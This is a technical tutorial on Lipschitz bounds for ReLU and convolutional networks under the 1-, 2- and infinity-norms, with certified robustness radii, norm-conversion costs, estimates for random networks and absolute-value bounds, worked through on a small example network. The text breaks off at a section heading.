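# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks in the 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm

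## Norms, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. A function with constant 2 can at most double a distance. Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down the inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with bounded Lipschitz constants.

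Machine learning researchers care about the Lipschitz constant mainly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter a neural network's prediction. Testing a network against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the class scores can change for a given change in the input. Together with the winning class's margin, it gives a size below which no change can alter the prediction, whether or not it comes from a known attack.

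Several definitions of size are in common use, and a change to an image can be tiny under one and huge under another. The Lipschitz constant, the matrix norms that bound it and the resulting guarantee all depend on which definition is chosen.

### Three measures of a small change

The p-norm of a vector x is (sum of |x_i|^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1. The 1-norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, the 2-norm is Euclidean length, and the infinity-norm, which is the limit as p grows, is the largest of those absolute values.

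The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors whose norm is at most 1. In the plane, the 1-norm gives a diamond with corners on the axes, the 2-norm a disc, and the infinity-norm a square with corners at (±1, ±1). A linear function always reaches its maximum over the diamond or the square at a corner. A corner of the diamond represents a change of 1 in a single coordinate, and a corner of the square represents a change of 1 in both.

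A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), can be treated as a vector of 784 numbers. A change of 0.01 in every pixel has an infinity-norm of 0.01, a 2-norm of 0.28 and a 1-norm of 7.84. Switching one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in all three norms. The faint overall change is therefore a hundred times smaller than the single-pixel change under the infinity-norm, but nearly eight times larger under the 1-norm.

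An infinity-norm limit lets an attacker change every pixel in an image, provided no pixel changes by much. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, makes this point when defining the norm. A 2-norm limit bounds the sum of the squared changes. The 2-norm can stay small when many pixels change slightly, as Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

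The 1-norm is used to model attacks that change a few pixels a lot. An attacker who may rewrite any t pixels is limited by the number of altered pixels, which is not a norm, and the set of images the attacker can reach is not convex. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) proves that, for an image at the centre of the box of allowed inputs, the smallest convex set containing all reachable images is the part of a 1-norm ball that lies inside the box. A 1-norm ball is thus the natural convex stand-in for "few pixels", although it also includes small changes to many pixels if their total size is within the ball's radius.

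None of these norms matches human perception exactly. Carlini and Wagner say so, and decline to pick a best one.

### The constant as a largest gradient

L_p denotes the Lipschitz constant when the p-norm measures both the inputs and the outputs. For a smooth function f with a single output, L_p is the largest q-norm of the gradient of f over all inputs, where q is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. L_1 therefore uses the infinity-norm of the gradient, L_2 uses the 2-norm, and L_infinity uses the 1-norm.

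The proof is short. A small step δ changes f by roughly the dot product of δ with the gradient g, and Hölder's inequality caps that product at ‖g‖ₚ′ · ‖δ‖ₚ, with p′ = q. Adding up small steps along the straight line between two inputs extends the cap to any distance. Conversely, for each norm some direction reaches the cap:

- Under the infinity-norm, move every coordinate by the same ε, each in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. The output changes by ε times the sum of the |g_i|. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, takes this same kind of step on the network's training loss.
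- Under the 2-norm, move along the gradient itself.
- Under the 1-norm, spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |g_i|.

Many networks use the activation ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which is not differentiable at zero, so the argument for smooth functions does not apply directly. The activation pattern, the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off, divides the input space into regions. Inside each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives L_2 as the largest gradient norm over these regions. Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), prove a general version for any pair of norms and for networks with several outputs. At points where the network is not differentiable, they use averages of the neighbouring gradients. The norm of an average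 is never larger than the largest norm among the gradients averaged, so these points do not raise the maximum.

The following small network illustrates the rule and is used again in later sections. Let f(x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x), with W1 = ((2, 2), (−1, 1)) and W2 = (1, 3), so that f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) + 3 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂). The two units switch on and off along perpendicular lines, so all four activation patterns occur.

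| Units on | Gradient | Its 1-norm | Its 2-norm | Its infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| second only | (−3, 3) | 6 | 4.24 | 3 |
| both | (−1, 5) | 6 | 5.10 | 5 |

The largest entry in each column gives L_∞ = 6, L_2 = √26 ≈ 5.10 and L_1 = 5. L_∞ comes from the 1-norm of the gradient and L_1 from its infinity-norm, because the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm used for the inputs.

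Such a listing must include only patterns that hold over a whole region. Jordan and Dimakis show what goes wrong otherwise with the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

The main obstacle is the number of patterns, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Earlier work had shown that computing L_2 exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate L_1 or L_∞ to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. Their exact method, LipMIP, uses a mixed-integer solver and takes exponential time in the worst case. They do not expect it to scale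 to large image classifiers, but if stopped early it still returns a valid upper bound, which is the most one can hope for with networks of practical size.

### Matrix norms and the layer-product bound

The upper bound that takes the least computation treats each layer separately and depends on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The induced norm ‖W‖ₚ measures this as the largest p-norm of Wv over all vectors v with p-norm at most 1. When the input and output use different norms, p→q means the p-norm for the input and the q-norm for the output. Three induced norms are easy to compute.

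Each entry of Wv is the dot product of one row of W with v. Under the infinity-norm, the entries of v can be anything from −1 to 1, so the dot product is largest when each entry of v is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the corresponding row entry. This maximum is the sum of the row's absolute entries, so ‖W‖∞ is the largest absolute row sum.

The corners of the 1-norm unit ball are the vectors with one nonzero entry, equal to ±1. Multiplying W by one of these gives a column of W, up to sign. Since ‖Wx‖₁ reaches its maximum over the ball at a corner, ‖W‖₁ is the largest absolute column sum.

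The operator 2-norm of W is its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. Iterative methods find it quickly, though it is not a simple sum of entries. For most other values of p, the operator p-norm is hard to compute.

The 1-norm of a matrix W is its largest absolute column sum, and the infinity-norm is its largest absolute row sum, so the 1-norm of W equals the infinity-norm of its transpose. The gradient rule also follows from the column-sum formula. In each linear region, the Jacobian of a network with one output has a single row, so its 1-norm is its largest absolute entry, which is the infinity-norm of the gradient.

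If one map stretches distances by at most a factor of a and the next by at most b, their composition stretches them by at most ab. For matrices this is submultiplicativity, ‖AB‖ₚ ≤ ‖A‖ₚ ‖B‖ₚ, and the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets out the same argument for any composition of Lipschitz functions. ReLU never changes a unit's output by more than its input changed, so a ReLU layer has constant 1 in every p-norm. Biases shift both outputs equally, so they don't affect the distance between them. The network's Lipschitz constant L_p is therefore at most the product of the induced p-norms of its weight matrices, which is the layer-product bound.

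For the example network, the absolute row sums of W1 are 4 and 2, and the only row of W2 has absolute sum 4, so the product of the infinity-norms is 4 · 4 = 16. The absolute column sums of W1 are both 3, and the largest entry of W2 is 3, so the product of the 1-norms is 3 · 3 = 9. The singular values of W1 are √8 and √2, and the 2-norm of W2 is √10, so the product of the 2-norms is √8 · √10 = √80 ≈ 8.94.

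All three products exceed the exact constants, the infinity-norm product by a factor of 2.7 and the other two by about 1.8. Reaching the infinity-norm product of 16 would require both hidden units to change by 4 in response to an input change of infinity-norm 1. But the second unit can change by at most 2, and the input change that achieves this, (−1, 1), leaves the first unit unchanged. The product combines the worst case of each layer regardless of whether one input can produce both. In a deep network this error can compound at every layer, and Brau and colleagues call the resulting estimate "overly pessimistic".

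### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier computes a vector of scores F(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the next highest. The certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

To find it, take the winning class c and any rival j. The lead F_c − F_j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The q-norm of that vector is 2^(1/q), so by Hölder's inequality an input change δ can shrink the lead by at most 2^(1/q) · L_p · ‖δ‖ₚ. The prediction survives as long as this is less than the margin, which means for every δ with

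‖δ‖ₚ < 2^(1/p − 1) · margin / L_p.

Luo and colleagues and Brau and colleagues give the same radius, with the power of 2 in the denominator. For the three norms it comes to:

- margin / (2 L_∞) for the infinity-norm
- margin / (√2 L_2) for the 2-norm
- margin / L_1 for the 1-norm

The factors differ because the norms limit changes in the scores differently. Under the infinity-norm, the winning score can fall by the full allowance while the rival rises by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by twice the allowance. Under the 1-norm, the two changes together cannot exceed the allowance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), derive the formula by finding the smallest change in the score vector that produces a tie. They also show that the formula is tight if only the Lipschitz constant is known, because some function with that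 constant reaches a tie at exactly the distance the formula gives.

Reducing L_p does not by itself enlarge the certified radius. Multiplying every score by one tenth reduces both L_p and the margin tenfold, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an input with a large margin, it predicts the same wrong class throughout the certified ball.

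The example network can serve as a two-class classifier. Because its output f(x) is never negative, we use f(x) − 3 as the score difference and predict the first class when it is positive. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradients. At the input (0, 1.2), both units are active, f equals 6, and the margin is 3.

Here f − 3 is already a difference of two scores, so the factor 2^(1/p − 1) does not apply and the radius is the margin divided by L_p. Applying the general formula to the score pair (f − 3, 0) would needlessly halve the infinity-norm radius, because the formula allows both scores to vary and the second is always 0. It is better to bound the score difference directly where possible.

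| | Infinity-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact L_p | 6 | 5.10 | 5 |
| Layer-product bound | 16 | 8.94 | 9 |
| Radius from exact L_p | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Radius from layer product | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

At this input the radii from the exact constants cannot be made larger. Moving by (0.5, −0.5) leads to (0.5, 0.7), where f is exactly 3 and the classes tie. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.6 also produces a tie, as does a step of length 0.59 against the gradient (−1, 5). The radii from the layer products are 38 to 57 per cent of these distances. The layer products also reverse which of the last two columns has the larger radius, although the network is the same.

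### Comparing radii across norms

Every vector has a 1-norm at least as large as its 2-norm, and a 2-norm at least as large as its infinity-norm. The same order holds for the distance to the nearest tie, for every classifier at every input. The order of 0.5, 0.59 and 0.6 therefore doesn't show that the network is weakest against infinity-norm changes.

The three numbers are the radii of differently shaped sets: a square of side 1 (area 1.00), a disc of radius 0.59 (area 1.09) and a diamond that reaches 0.6 along each axis (area 0.72). The diamond has the largest radius but the smallest area. The change (0.49, 0.49) lies inside only the square, and the change (0.595, 0) lies inside only the diamond.

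Croce and Hein, in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), give the general condition for neither ball to contain the other. For d input dimensions and two norms p < s with radii r_p and r_s, it is d^(1/p − 1/s) · r_s > r_p > r_s. For the 1-norm and the infinity-norm in the example, this becomes 1 > 0.6 > 0.5, and the other two pairs also satisfy the condition. Their experiments suggest that the difference matters on real images. On normally trained networks, at the radii they chose, none of the adversarial examples found with a 1-norm or infinity-norm attack lay inside the other norm's ball.

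The relevant radius therefore depends on the changes one expects in the input. The infinity-norm radius suits a slight shift in brightness across a whole image, and the 1-norm radius suits a few dead pixels.

Certificates in the 1-norm and infinity-norm can still be combined to give one in the 2-norm. If a prediction is safe in both the square and the diamond, it is safe in their union, and the largest disc inside that union has radius √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51. Croce and Hein observe that the safe region is larger for a linear classifier, because its boundary is a straight line, and a straight line that misses both shapes also misses their convex hull. Around (0, 1.2) the example network is linear throughout both shapes, and the largest disc inside their hull has radius 0.59, exactly the 2-norm radius from the table. The gain grows with dimension. For 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour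 image, the hull can hold a 2-norm ball about 5.3 times as wide as the union can.

Croce and Hein used this observation to design a training method that pushes decision boundaries and the borders of the linear regions away from the training points in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, which gives guarantees for every p-norm in between. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) applies the same geometry to adversarial training, which improves robustness but does not prove it. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) presents its method, CURE, as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, but this claim seems inconsistent with Croce and Hein's earlier results.

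## Random ReLU networks and the cost of converting between norms

Many certification methods bound only L_2, because the spectral norm is quick to compute and easy to control during training. A bound on L_2 also limits L_∞ and L_1, but with an extra factor that depends on the number of inputs or outputs. Suppose a network has d inputs and n outputs, and an input change δ produces an output change Δ. The infinity-norm of a vector never exceeds its 2-norm, and the 2-norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its infinity-norm, so

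‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L_2 ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · L_2 ‖δ‖∞.

Hence L_∞ ≤ √d · L_2. For the 1-norm the loss comes at the other end of the network:

‖Δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √n · L_2 ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · L_2 ‖δ‖₁,

which gives L_1 ≤ √n · L_2. An image classifier may have thousands of inputs and only ten outputs, so the infinity-norm conversion usually costs far more.

The factors √d and √n cannot be improved without knowing more about the network, because some functions attain them. The function (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d has L_2 = 1 and L_∞ = √d, and a map that copies one input to n outputs, each divided by √n, has L_2 = 1 and L_1 = √n. The example network has L_2 = 5.10, which implies L_∞ ≤ 7.21 and L_1 ≤ 5.10. The exact values are L_∞ = 6 and L_1 = 5.

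### Converting once

The conversion should happen once, from the network's inputs to its outputs. Converting the norm of each weight matrix separately multiplies the bound by the square root of the layer's input width every time. With 3,072 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 units, a single conversion multiplies the 2-norm bound by about 55, while converting at every layer multiplies it by 55 · 32³, or about 1.8 million. The hidden layers need no conversion because the 2-norm bound on one layer's output is also the bound on the next layer's input.

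In the example network, the 2-norm layer product of 8.94 becomes 12.6 after one conversion and 17.9 after two. The infinity-norm layer product is 16, so here converting once from the 2-norm gives a better bound on L_∞ than the direct calculation. The direct calculation is better if every layer is the identity, because the infinity-norm product is then 1 and the converted bound is √d. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

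Converting the radius gives a stronger certificate than converting the Lipschitz constant. A 2-norm radius r guarantees an infinity-norm radius of r/√d, because any change with an infinity-norm below r/√d has a 2-norm below r. Substituting √d · L_2 for L_∞ in margin / (2 L_∞) gives a radius smaller by a factor of √2. A 2-norm radius r also guarantees a 1-norm radius of r, whereas substituting √n · L_2 for L_1 would give a radius 2.2 times smaller for ten classes.

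The infinity-norm loss is severe on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Each image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 numbers. A 2-norm radius of 36/255, a common benchmark, guarantees only about 0.65/255 in the infinity-norm. Pixels stored with 8 bits change in steps of 1/255, so this guarantee covers no possible change to such an image. Guaranteeing 8/255, a common infinity-norm benchmark, would require a 2-norm radius of about 1.74, twelve times as large. Networks designed for the infinity-norm avoid this conversion.

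### Interpolating between the 1-norm and the infinity-norm

If both L_1 and L_∞ are known, they limit every L_p in between without any dimension factor:

L_p ≤ L_1^(1/p) · L_∞^(1 − 1/p).

This is a special case of the Riesz–Thorin interpolation theorem, and for matrices it follows from Hölder's inequality. Let A have entries a_ij, and let q be the dual exponent of p. Splitting |a_ij| into |a_ij|^(1/q) · |a_ij|^(1/p) and applying Hölder's inequality to row i gives

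|(Av)_i|^p ≤ (Σ_j |a_ij|)^(p/q) · Σ_j |a_ij| |v_j|^p.

The first factor is at most ‖A‖∞^(p/q), because it contains an absolute row sum. Summing over i turns the second factor into absolute column sums, each at most ‖A‖₁, multiplied by |v_j|^p. Taking the p-th root gives ‖A‖ₚ ≤ ‖A‖₁^(1/p) · ‖A‖∞^(1/q). Since L_p is the largest p-norm among a ReLU network's Jacobians, the same inequality holds for the network.

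In the example network, the rule gives L_2 ≤ √(5 · 6) = √30 ≈ 5.48, which is 7 per cent above the exact 5.10. Converting from L_1 alone gives 7.07, and converting from L_∞ alone gives 6. For a single output, the rule is exact when the nonzero entries of the gradient all have the same size, but the entries of the gradient that determines L_2, (−1, 5), differ greatly in size. The rule also gives a looser result when L_1 and L_∞ are replaced by loose upper bounds. With the layer products 9 and 16 in place of the exact constants, it gives 12, which is worse than the 2-norm layer product.

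Applied to certified radii, the rule says that the p-norm radius is at least r_1^(1/p) · r_∞^(1 − 1/p), a weighted geometric mean. Croce and Hein reach almost the same formula by geometry. Their theorem requires a piecewise linear network and a correctly classified input. For both the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, one computes the distance from the input to the nearest border of its linear region and the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane, and keeps the smaller of the two. Call the results ρ_1 and ρ_∞, and let α be the fractional part of ρ_1/ρ_∞. The p-norm radius is then at least

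ρ_1 / (ρ_1/ρ_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

The expression equals the geometric mean of the two radii when ρ_1/ρ_∞ is a whole number, because α is then zero, and is slightly larger otherwise. For the example's radii of 0.6 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.55, while the expression gives the earlier 0.59.

The restriction to one linear region is unnecessary when the radii come from global Lipschitz constants of the score difference. Every gradient then has an infinity-norm of at most L_1 and a 1-norm of at most L_∞. Its dot product with a point in the convex hull of the two balls is largest at a corner of one of them, where it is at most the margin. The whole hull is therefore safe, even if it spans several linear regions.

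With Croce and Hein's radii for CIFAR-10, 2 in the 1-norm and 2/255 in the infinity-norm, norm inequalities guarantee a 2-norm radius of 0.036. Using the union of the two balls raises this only to 0.037, while using their convex hull raises it to 0.125. The hull's advantage over the union is greatest when the ratio of the radii is √d, and at that ratio it grows roughly like the fourth root of d.

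Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show that knowing only one of the two radii is much less useful. They trained a small convolutional network with a method by Wong and Kolter that optimizes a provable infinity-norm guarantee. On 1,000 test images, the provable upper bound on its error was 48.0 per cent for infinity-norm changes up to 2/255, 66.1 per cent for 2-norm changes up to 0.1, and 100 per cent for 1-norm changes up to 2. The 1-norm attacks they tried raised the error only to 51.9 per cent, so the 100 per cent bound may be largely due to the weakness of the verifier.

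Their own training method, which enlarges both distances, brought the three limits to 63.8, 53.6 and 63.4 per cent, and the limit for all three kinds of change together to 64.6 per cent. But its error on unaltered images was 47.0 per cent, twice that of normal training.

### The constants of a random network

How much a Lipschitz bound loosens when converted between norms depends on the network, and the exact constants of trained networks are usually too hard to compute. Networks with random weights are easier to analyse, and every network has random weights when training starts. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates L_p for such networks for every p from 1 to infinity.

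The networks are fully connected, with d inputs, one output and k hidden layers of N ReLU units each. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. This is a variant of the He initialization that is common in practice. ReLU sets about half the units to zero, and the factor of 2 in the variance compensates, so a hidden layer without biases preserves the squared 2-norm of its input on average.

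For networks without biases, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on d, k, N or p. With high probability, L_p is of order

- √d · √(1 + ln k) for p between 1 and 2
- d^(1 − 1/p) · √(1 + ln k) for p from 2 to infinity.

L_1 and L_2 are thus of order √d, while L_∞ is of order d. Depth has little effect, because the factor √(1 + ln k) is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, an earlier paper on the 2-norm, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved matching bounds only for one hidden layer. Their upper bound for deeper networks grew exponentially with depth.

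The layer-product bound also grows exponentially with depth. A random matrix between two hidden layers has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so each further hidden layer multiplies the 2-norm product by that amount, even though the matrix and ReLU together leave the length of a typical vector unchanged. The infinity-norm product grows much faster because the absolute entries in a row add up to about 1.1 √N. At a width of 1,024, each extra layer multiplies this product by more than 36, while the true L_∞ barely changes.

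A single conversion, by contrast, loses almost nothing for random ReLU networks. Dirksen and colleagues prove their upper bound only for the 2-norm and then convert it, using L_p ≤ L_2 for p below 2 and L_p ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) · L_2 for p above 2. Their lower bounds match the result, although they remark that the conversion might look loose. The factor √d between L_2 and L_∞ therefore reflects a real difference in these networks' sensitivity.

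The interpolation rule does worse. With L_1 of order √d and L_∞ of order d, it gives a bound on L_2 of order d^(3/4), which is too large by a factor of order d^(1/4), or about 7 for CIFAR-10. This can happen, for example, when a gradient has one entry of √d and all others equal to 1. Its infinity-norm is √d and its 1-norm is about d, but its 2-norm is only about √(2d).

Biases leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds. The lower bounds hold for any biases. As r grows, f(rx)/r approaches the output at x of the same network without biases, so deleting the biases cannot raise L_p. The upper bounds require the biases to follow a symmetric distribution with bounded density. If that distribution is fixed and has sufficiently light tails, the factor √(1 + ln k) becomes √k + √(ln N).

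The extra √k comes from the region near the origin, where biases matter. In the proof, the radius of this region grows like 3^k, and the proof must cover the region with a fine grid of points. The proof does not establish whether real networks with biases ever reach the larger bound. With one hidden layer the gap disappears, and the orders √d and d^(1 − 1/p) hold for all biases.

### Why the behaviour changes at p = 2

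A random linear map makes the change at p = 2 easier to understand. If g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussians, the function g · x has gradient g everywhere, so its L_p is exactly the q-norm of g. The table compares the order of magnitude of this L_p with that of a random ReLU network without biases.

| Norm | Random linear map | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | √(ln d) | √d · √(1 + ln k) |
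| 2-norm | √d | √d · √(1 + ln k) |
| Infinity-norm | d | d · √(1 + ln k) |

Apart from the depth factor, the two differ only for p below 2, which includes the 1-norm row. For d = 3,072 inputs, the largest entry of g is around 4, whereas √d is about 55.

At any single input chosen in advance, the ReLU network behaves like the linear map. The network's gradient there is the transpose of the first weight matrix applied to a vector that depends on the later layers. Dirksen and colleagues show that, in every norm, this gradient has the same order of magnitude as a Gaussian vector. In particular, its largest entry is only of order √(ln d).

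But L_1 is the largest gradient entry over all linear regions, not just the one around a chosen input. The maximum of M independent standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln M). A linear map has only d gradient entries, so their maximum is of order √(ln d). In a ReLU network, the gradient also varies with the input, and the number of well-separated inputs that fit on the unit sphere in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. If the gradients at those inputs are different enough, the maximum of even a single gradient entry over them is of order √d.

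The main step of the proof is showing that the gradients differ enough. With one hidden layer, the first gradient entry is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's output weight times its weight on the first input coordinate. The number of units that are active for one input but not another is proportional to the distance between the two inputs, so the sums for well-separated inputs are only partly correlated. The weights on the first coordinate also help determine which units are active, but the proof avoids this dependence by considering only inputs whose first coordinate is zero.

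That technique fails in deeper networks, so the proof instead compares the outputs at x + hν and x − hν, for a fixed direction ν and a step h of about 1/k. Two inputs only about 1/k apart already give clearly different results. The logarithm of the number of inputs with this spacing on the sphere is of order d(1 + ln k), and the square root of that logarithm gives the full bound, including the depth factor.

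OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested this approach and drafted the proof, which the authors checked and rewrote. Their previous preprint lacked the depth factor in the lower bound, and for p below 2 it required a width that grew faster than exponentially with depth.

For p ≥ 2, maximizing over inputs matters much less. The gradient at a single input already has a 2-norm of order √d and a 1-norm of order d, and the maximum over inputs is larger only by the slowly growing depth factor. The global L_2 and L_∞ therefore describe the sensitivity at a typical input fairly well, but the global L_1 reflects rare regions where one coordinate has an unusually strong effect. For d = 3,072, it exceeds the sensitivity at a typical input by a factor of order √(d / ln d), about 20. A certified radius computed from the global L_1 could be much smaller than necessary at a typical input if no such region is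 nearby.

### What initialization leaves open

The theorem applies only to very wide networks, since it requires N to be at least a constant times d · k⁶ · (1 + ln k). For CIFAR-10 inputs and three hidden layers, that is 4.7 million units per layer even if the unspecified constant is only 1. Narrower networks may well behave in the same way, but the theorem does not cover them or convolutional layers.

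Every step depends on the weights being independent Gaussians, which they no longer are after training. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. They cite a 2026 conference paper by Evangelidis and Krahmer that studies L_2 during "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values. That paper gives only upper bounds, and only for smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU.

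The ratio between the constants may also change during training. At initialization, L_∞ is about √d times L_2 because the gradient spreads over all the inputs. If a network learned to rely on only a few pixels, the ratio would be close to 1, and multiplying L_2 by √d would overstate L_∞ by a factor of almost √d.

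## Absolute-value bounds for ReLU and convolutional networks

The layer-product bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including the absolute value |t|, whose slope can be −1. ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, but the bound does not use this restriction. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason the product of spectral norms is so loose.

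*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) combines the slope restriction with the fact that changing the signs of a matrix's entries does not change its 1-norm or infinity-norm, though it can change its 2-norm. The resulting bounds are named K1, K3 and K4, where the digits do not refer to norms.

### Splitting each ReLU layer in two

For a network with k hidden layers, the chain rule gives the Jacobian at almost every input as

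J = W_{k+1} D_k W_k … D_1 W_1.

Each D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. (Smooth activations such as the sigmoid give entries in between.) L_p is the largest norm of J over the activation patterns that some input produces. Let K be the largest norm over all patterns, whether or not an input produces them. Then L_p ≤ K, but computing K directly means checking 2^n patterns for n hidden units.

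The next step is to write D = (I + Z)/2, where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer this gives

W2 D W1 = ½ W2 W1 + ½ W2 Z W1.

The first term is half the matrix of the network with its ReLUs removed, and it doesn't depend on the input. Z cannot lengthen a vector in any p-norm, so the triangle inequality gives

K1 = ½ (‖W2 W1‖ + ‖W2‖ ‖W1‖).

In the example network W2 W1 = (−1, 5), which has an induced infinity-norm of 6, so K1 = ½ (6 + 16) = 11. With two hidden layers there are four terms:

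K1 = ¼ (‖W3 W2 W1‖ + ‖W3‖ ‖W2 W1‖ + ‖W3 W2‖ ‖W1‖ + ‖W3‖ ‖W2‖ ‖W1‖).

In general, with k hidden layers, the product of weight matrices can be cut or left uncut at each hidden layer, which gives 2^k terms. Each term is at most the layer product, so their average, K1, is too. K1 improves on the layer product through cancellation when neighbouring matrices are multiplied before taking the norm.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019) introduced this bound for the 2-norm in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. They write an activation as (1 − α)t + αQ(t), where Q has Lipschitz constant 1. For ReLU, α is ½, because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. For the absolute value, α is 1, and their bound equals the layer product. Pintore and Després show that K1 is valid in every p-norm.

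Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that uses only the norm of each product of consecutive weight matrices, which avoids adding up 2^k terms. For 20 hidden layers, it requires 231 norms instead of about a million terms.

### Removing the signs

The infinity-norm of a matrix W is its largest absolute row sum, and the 1-norm is its largest absolute column sum. Replacing every entry of W with its absolute value gives a matrix |W| with the same infinity-norm and 1-norm.

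Each entry of J is a sum over the paths from one input to one output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. The absolute value of the entry is therefore at most the sum of the absolute products over all paths, which is the corresponding entry of |W_{k+1}| … |W_1|. This gives the second bound,

K3 = ‖ |W_{k+1}| … |W_1| ‖.

K3 is exact when no weight is negative, because a large positive input then turns on every unit that any input can affect.

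K4 combines the two ideas by expanding first and taking absolute values afterwards. For one hidden layer,

K4 = ½ (‖W2 W1‖ + ‖ |W2| |W1| ‖),

and for two,

K4 = ¼ (‖W3 W2 W1‖ + ‖ |W3| |W2 W1| ‖ + ‖ |W3 W2| |W1| ‖ + ‖ |W3| |W2| |W1| ‖).

The order of operations matters. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in |W2 W1|, but not in |W2| |W1|.

Three short arguments establish how the bounds compare in the 1-norm and the infinity-norm:

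- K ≤ K4, because the entries of Z are at most 1 in absolute value. Every entry of |W3 Z W2 W1|, for example, is at most the same entry of |W3| |W2 W1|.
- K4 ≤ K1, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and removing signs leaves each norm unchanged. The second term above is therefore at most ‖W3‖ ‖W2 W1‖, and the other terms work the same way.
- K4 ≤ K3, because every entry of |W2 W1| is at most the same entry of |W2| |W1|. Making the entries of a nonnegative matrix larger cannot reduce its row or column sums, so each of the 2^k terms is at most K3, and so is their average.

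Therefore L ≤ K ≤ K4 ≤ min(K1, K3), and both K1 and K3 are at most the layer product. Either K1 or K3 can be smaller.

For the example network, |W2| |W1| = (5, 5), with an infinity-norm of 10 and a 1-norm of 5.

| Bound | Infinity-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 16 | 9 |
| K1 | 11 | 7 |
| K3 | 10 | 5 |
| K4 | 8 | 5 |
| Exact constant | 6 | 5 |

At the input (0, 1.2), K4 certifies an infinity-norm radius of 0.375. This is twice the radius from the layer product and three quarters of the exact radius, 0.5. In the 1-norm, K3 and K4 both give the exact radius of 0.6.

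Converting a 2-norm bound sometimes gives a tighter infinity-norm bound than computing one directly. Multiplying the exact 2-norm constant by √2 gives 7.21, which is below K4. But the exact 2-norm constant is rarely known, and any 2-norm bound above 5.66 exceeds K4 after conversion. The 2-norm layer product is 8.94, so it gives a looser bound than K4.

K4 has no recursion like the one for K1, because each of its norms covers a whole product. Pintore and Després point out that the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. The cost disappears if one adds the matrices first and takes a single norm at the end. Let B_t be the sum of all the absolute-value products for the first t layers. Then

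B_t = |W_t … W_1| + Σ_{r<t} |W_t … W_{r+1}| B_r,

so the number of matrix products grows only with the square of the depth. The norm of B_{k+1}/2^k is still an upper bound on L, and by the triangle inequality it is at most K4.

### Why signs matter in the 2-norm

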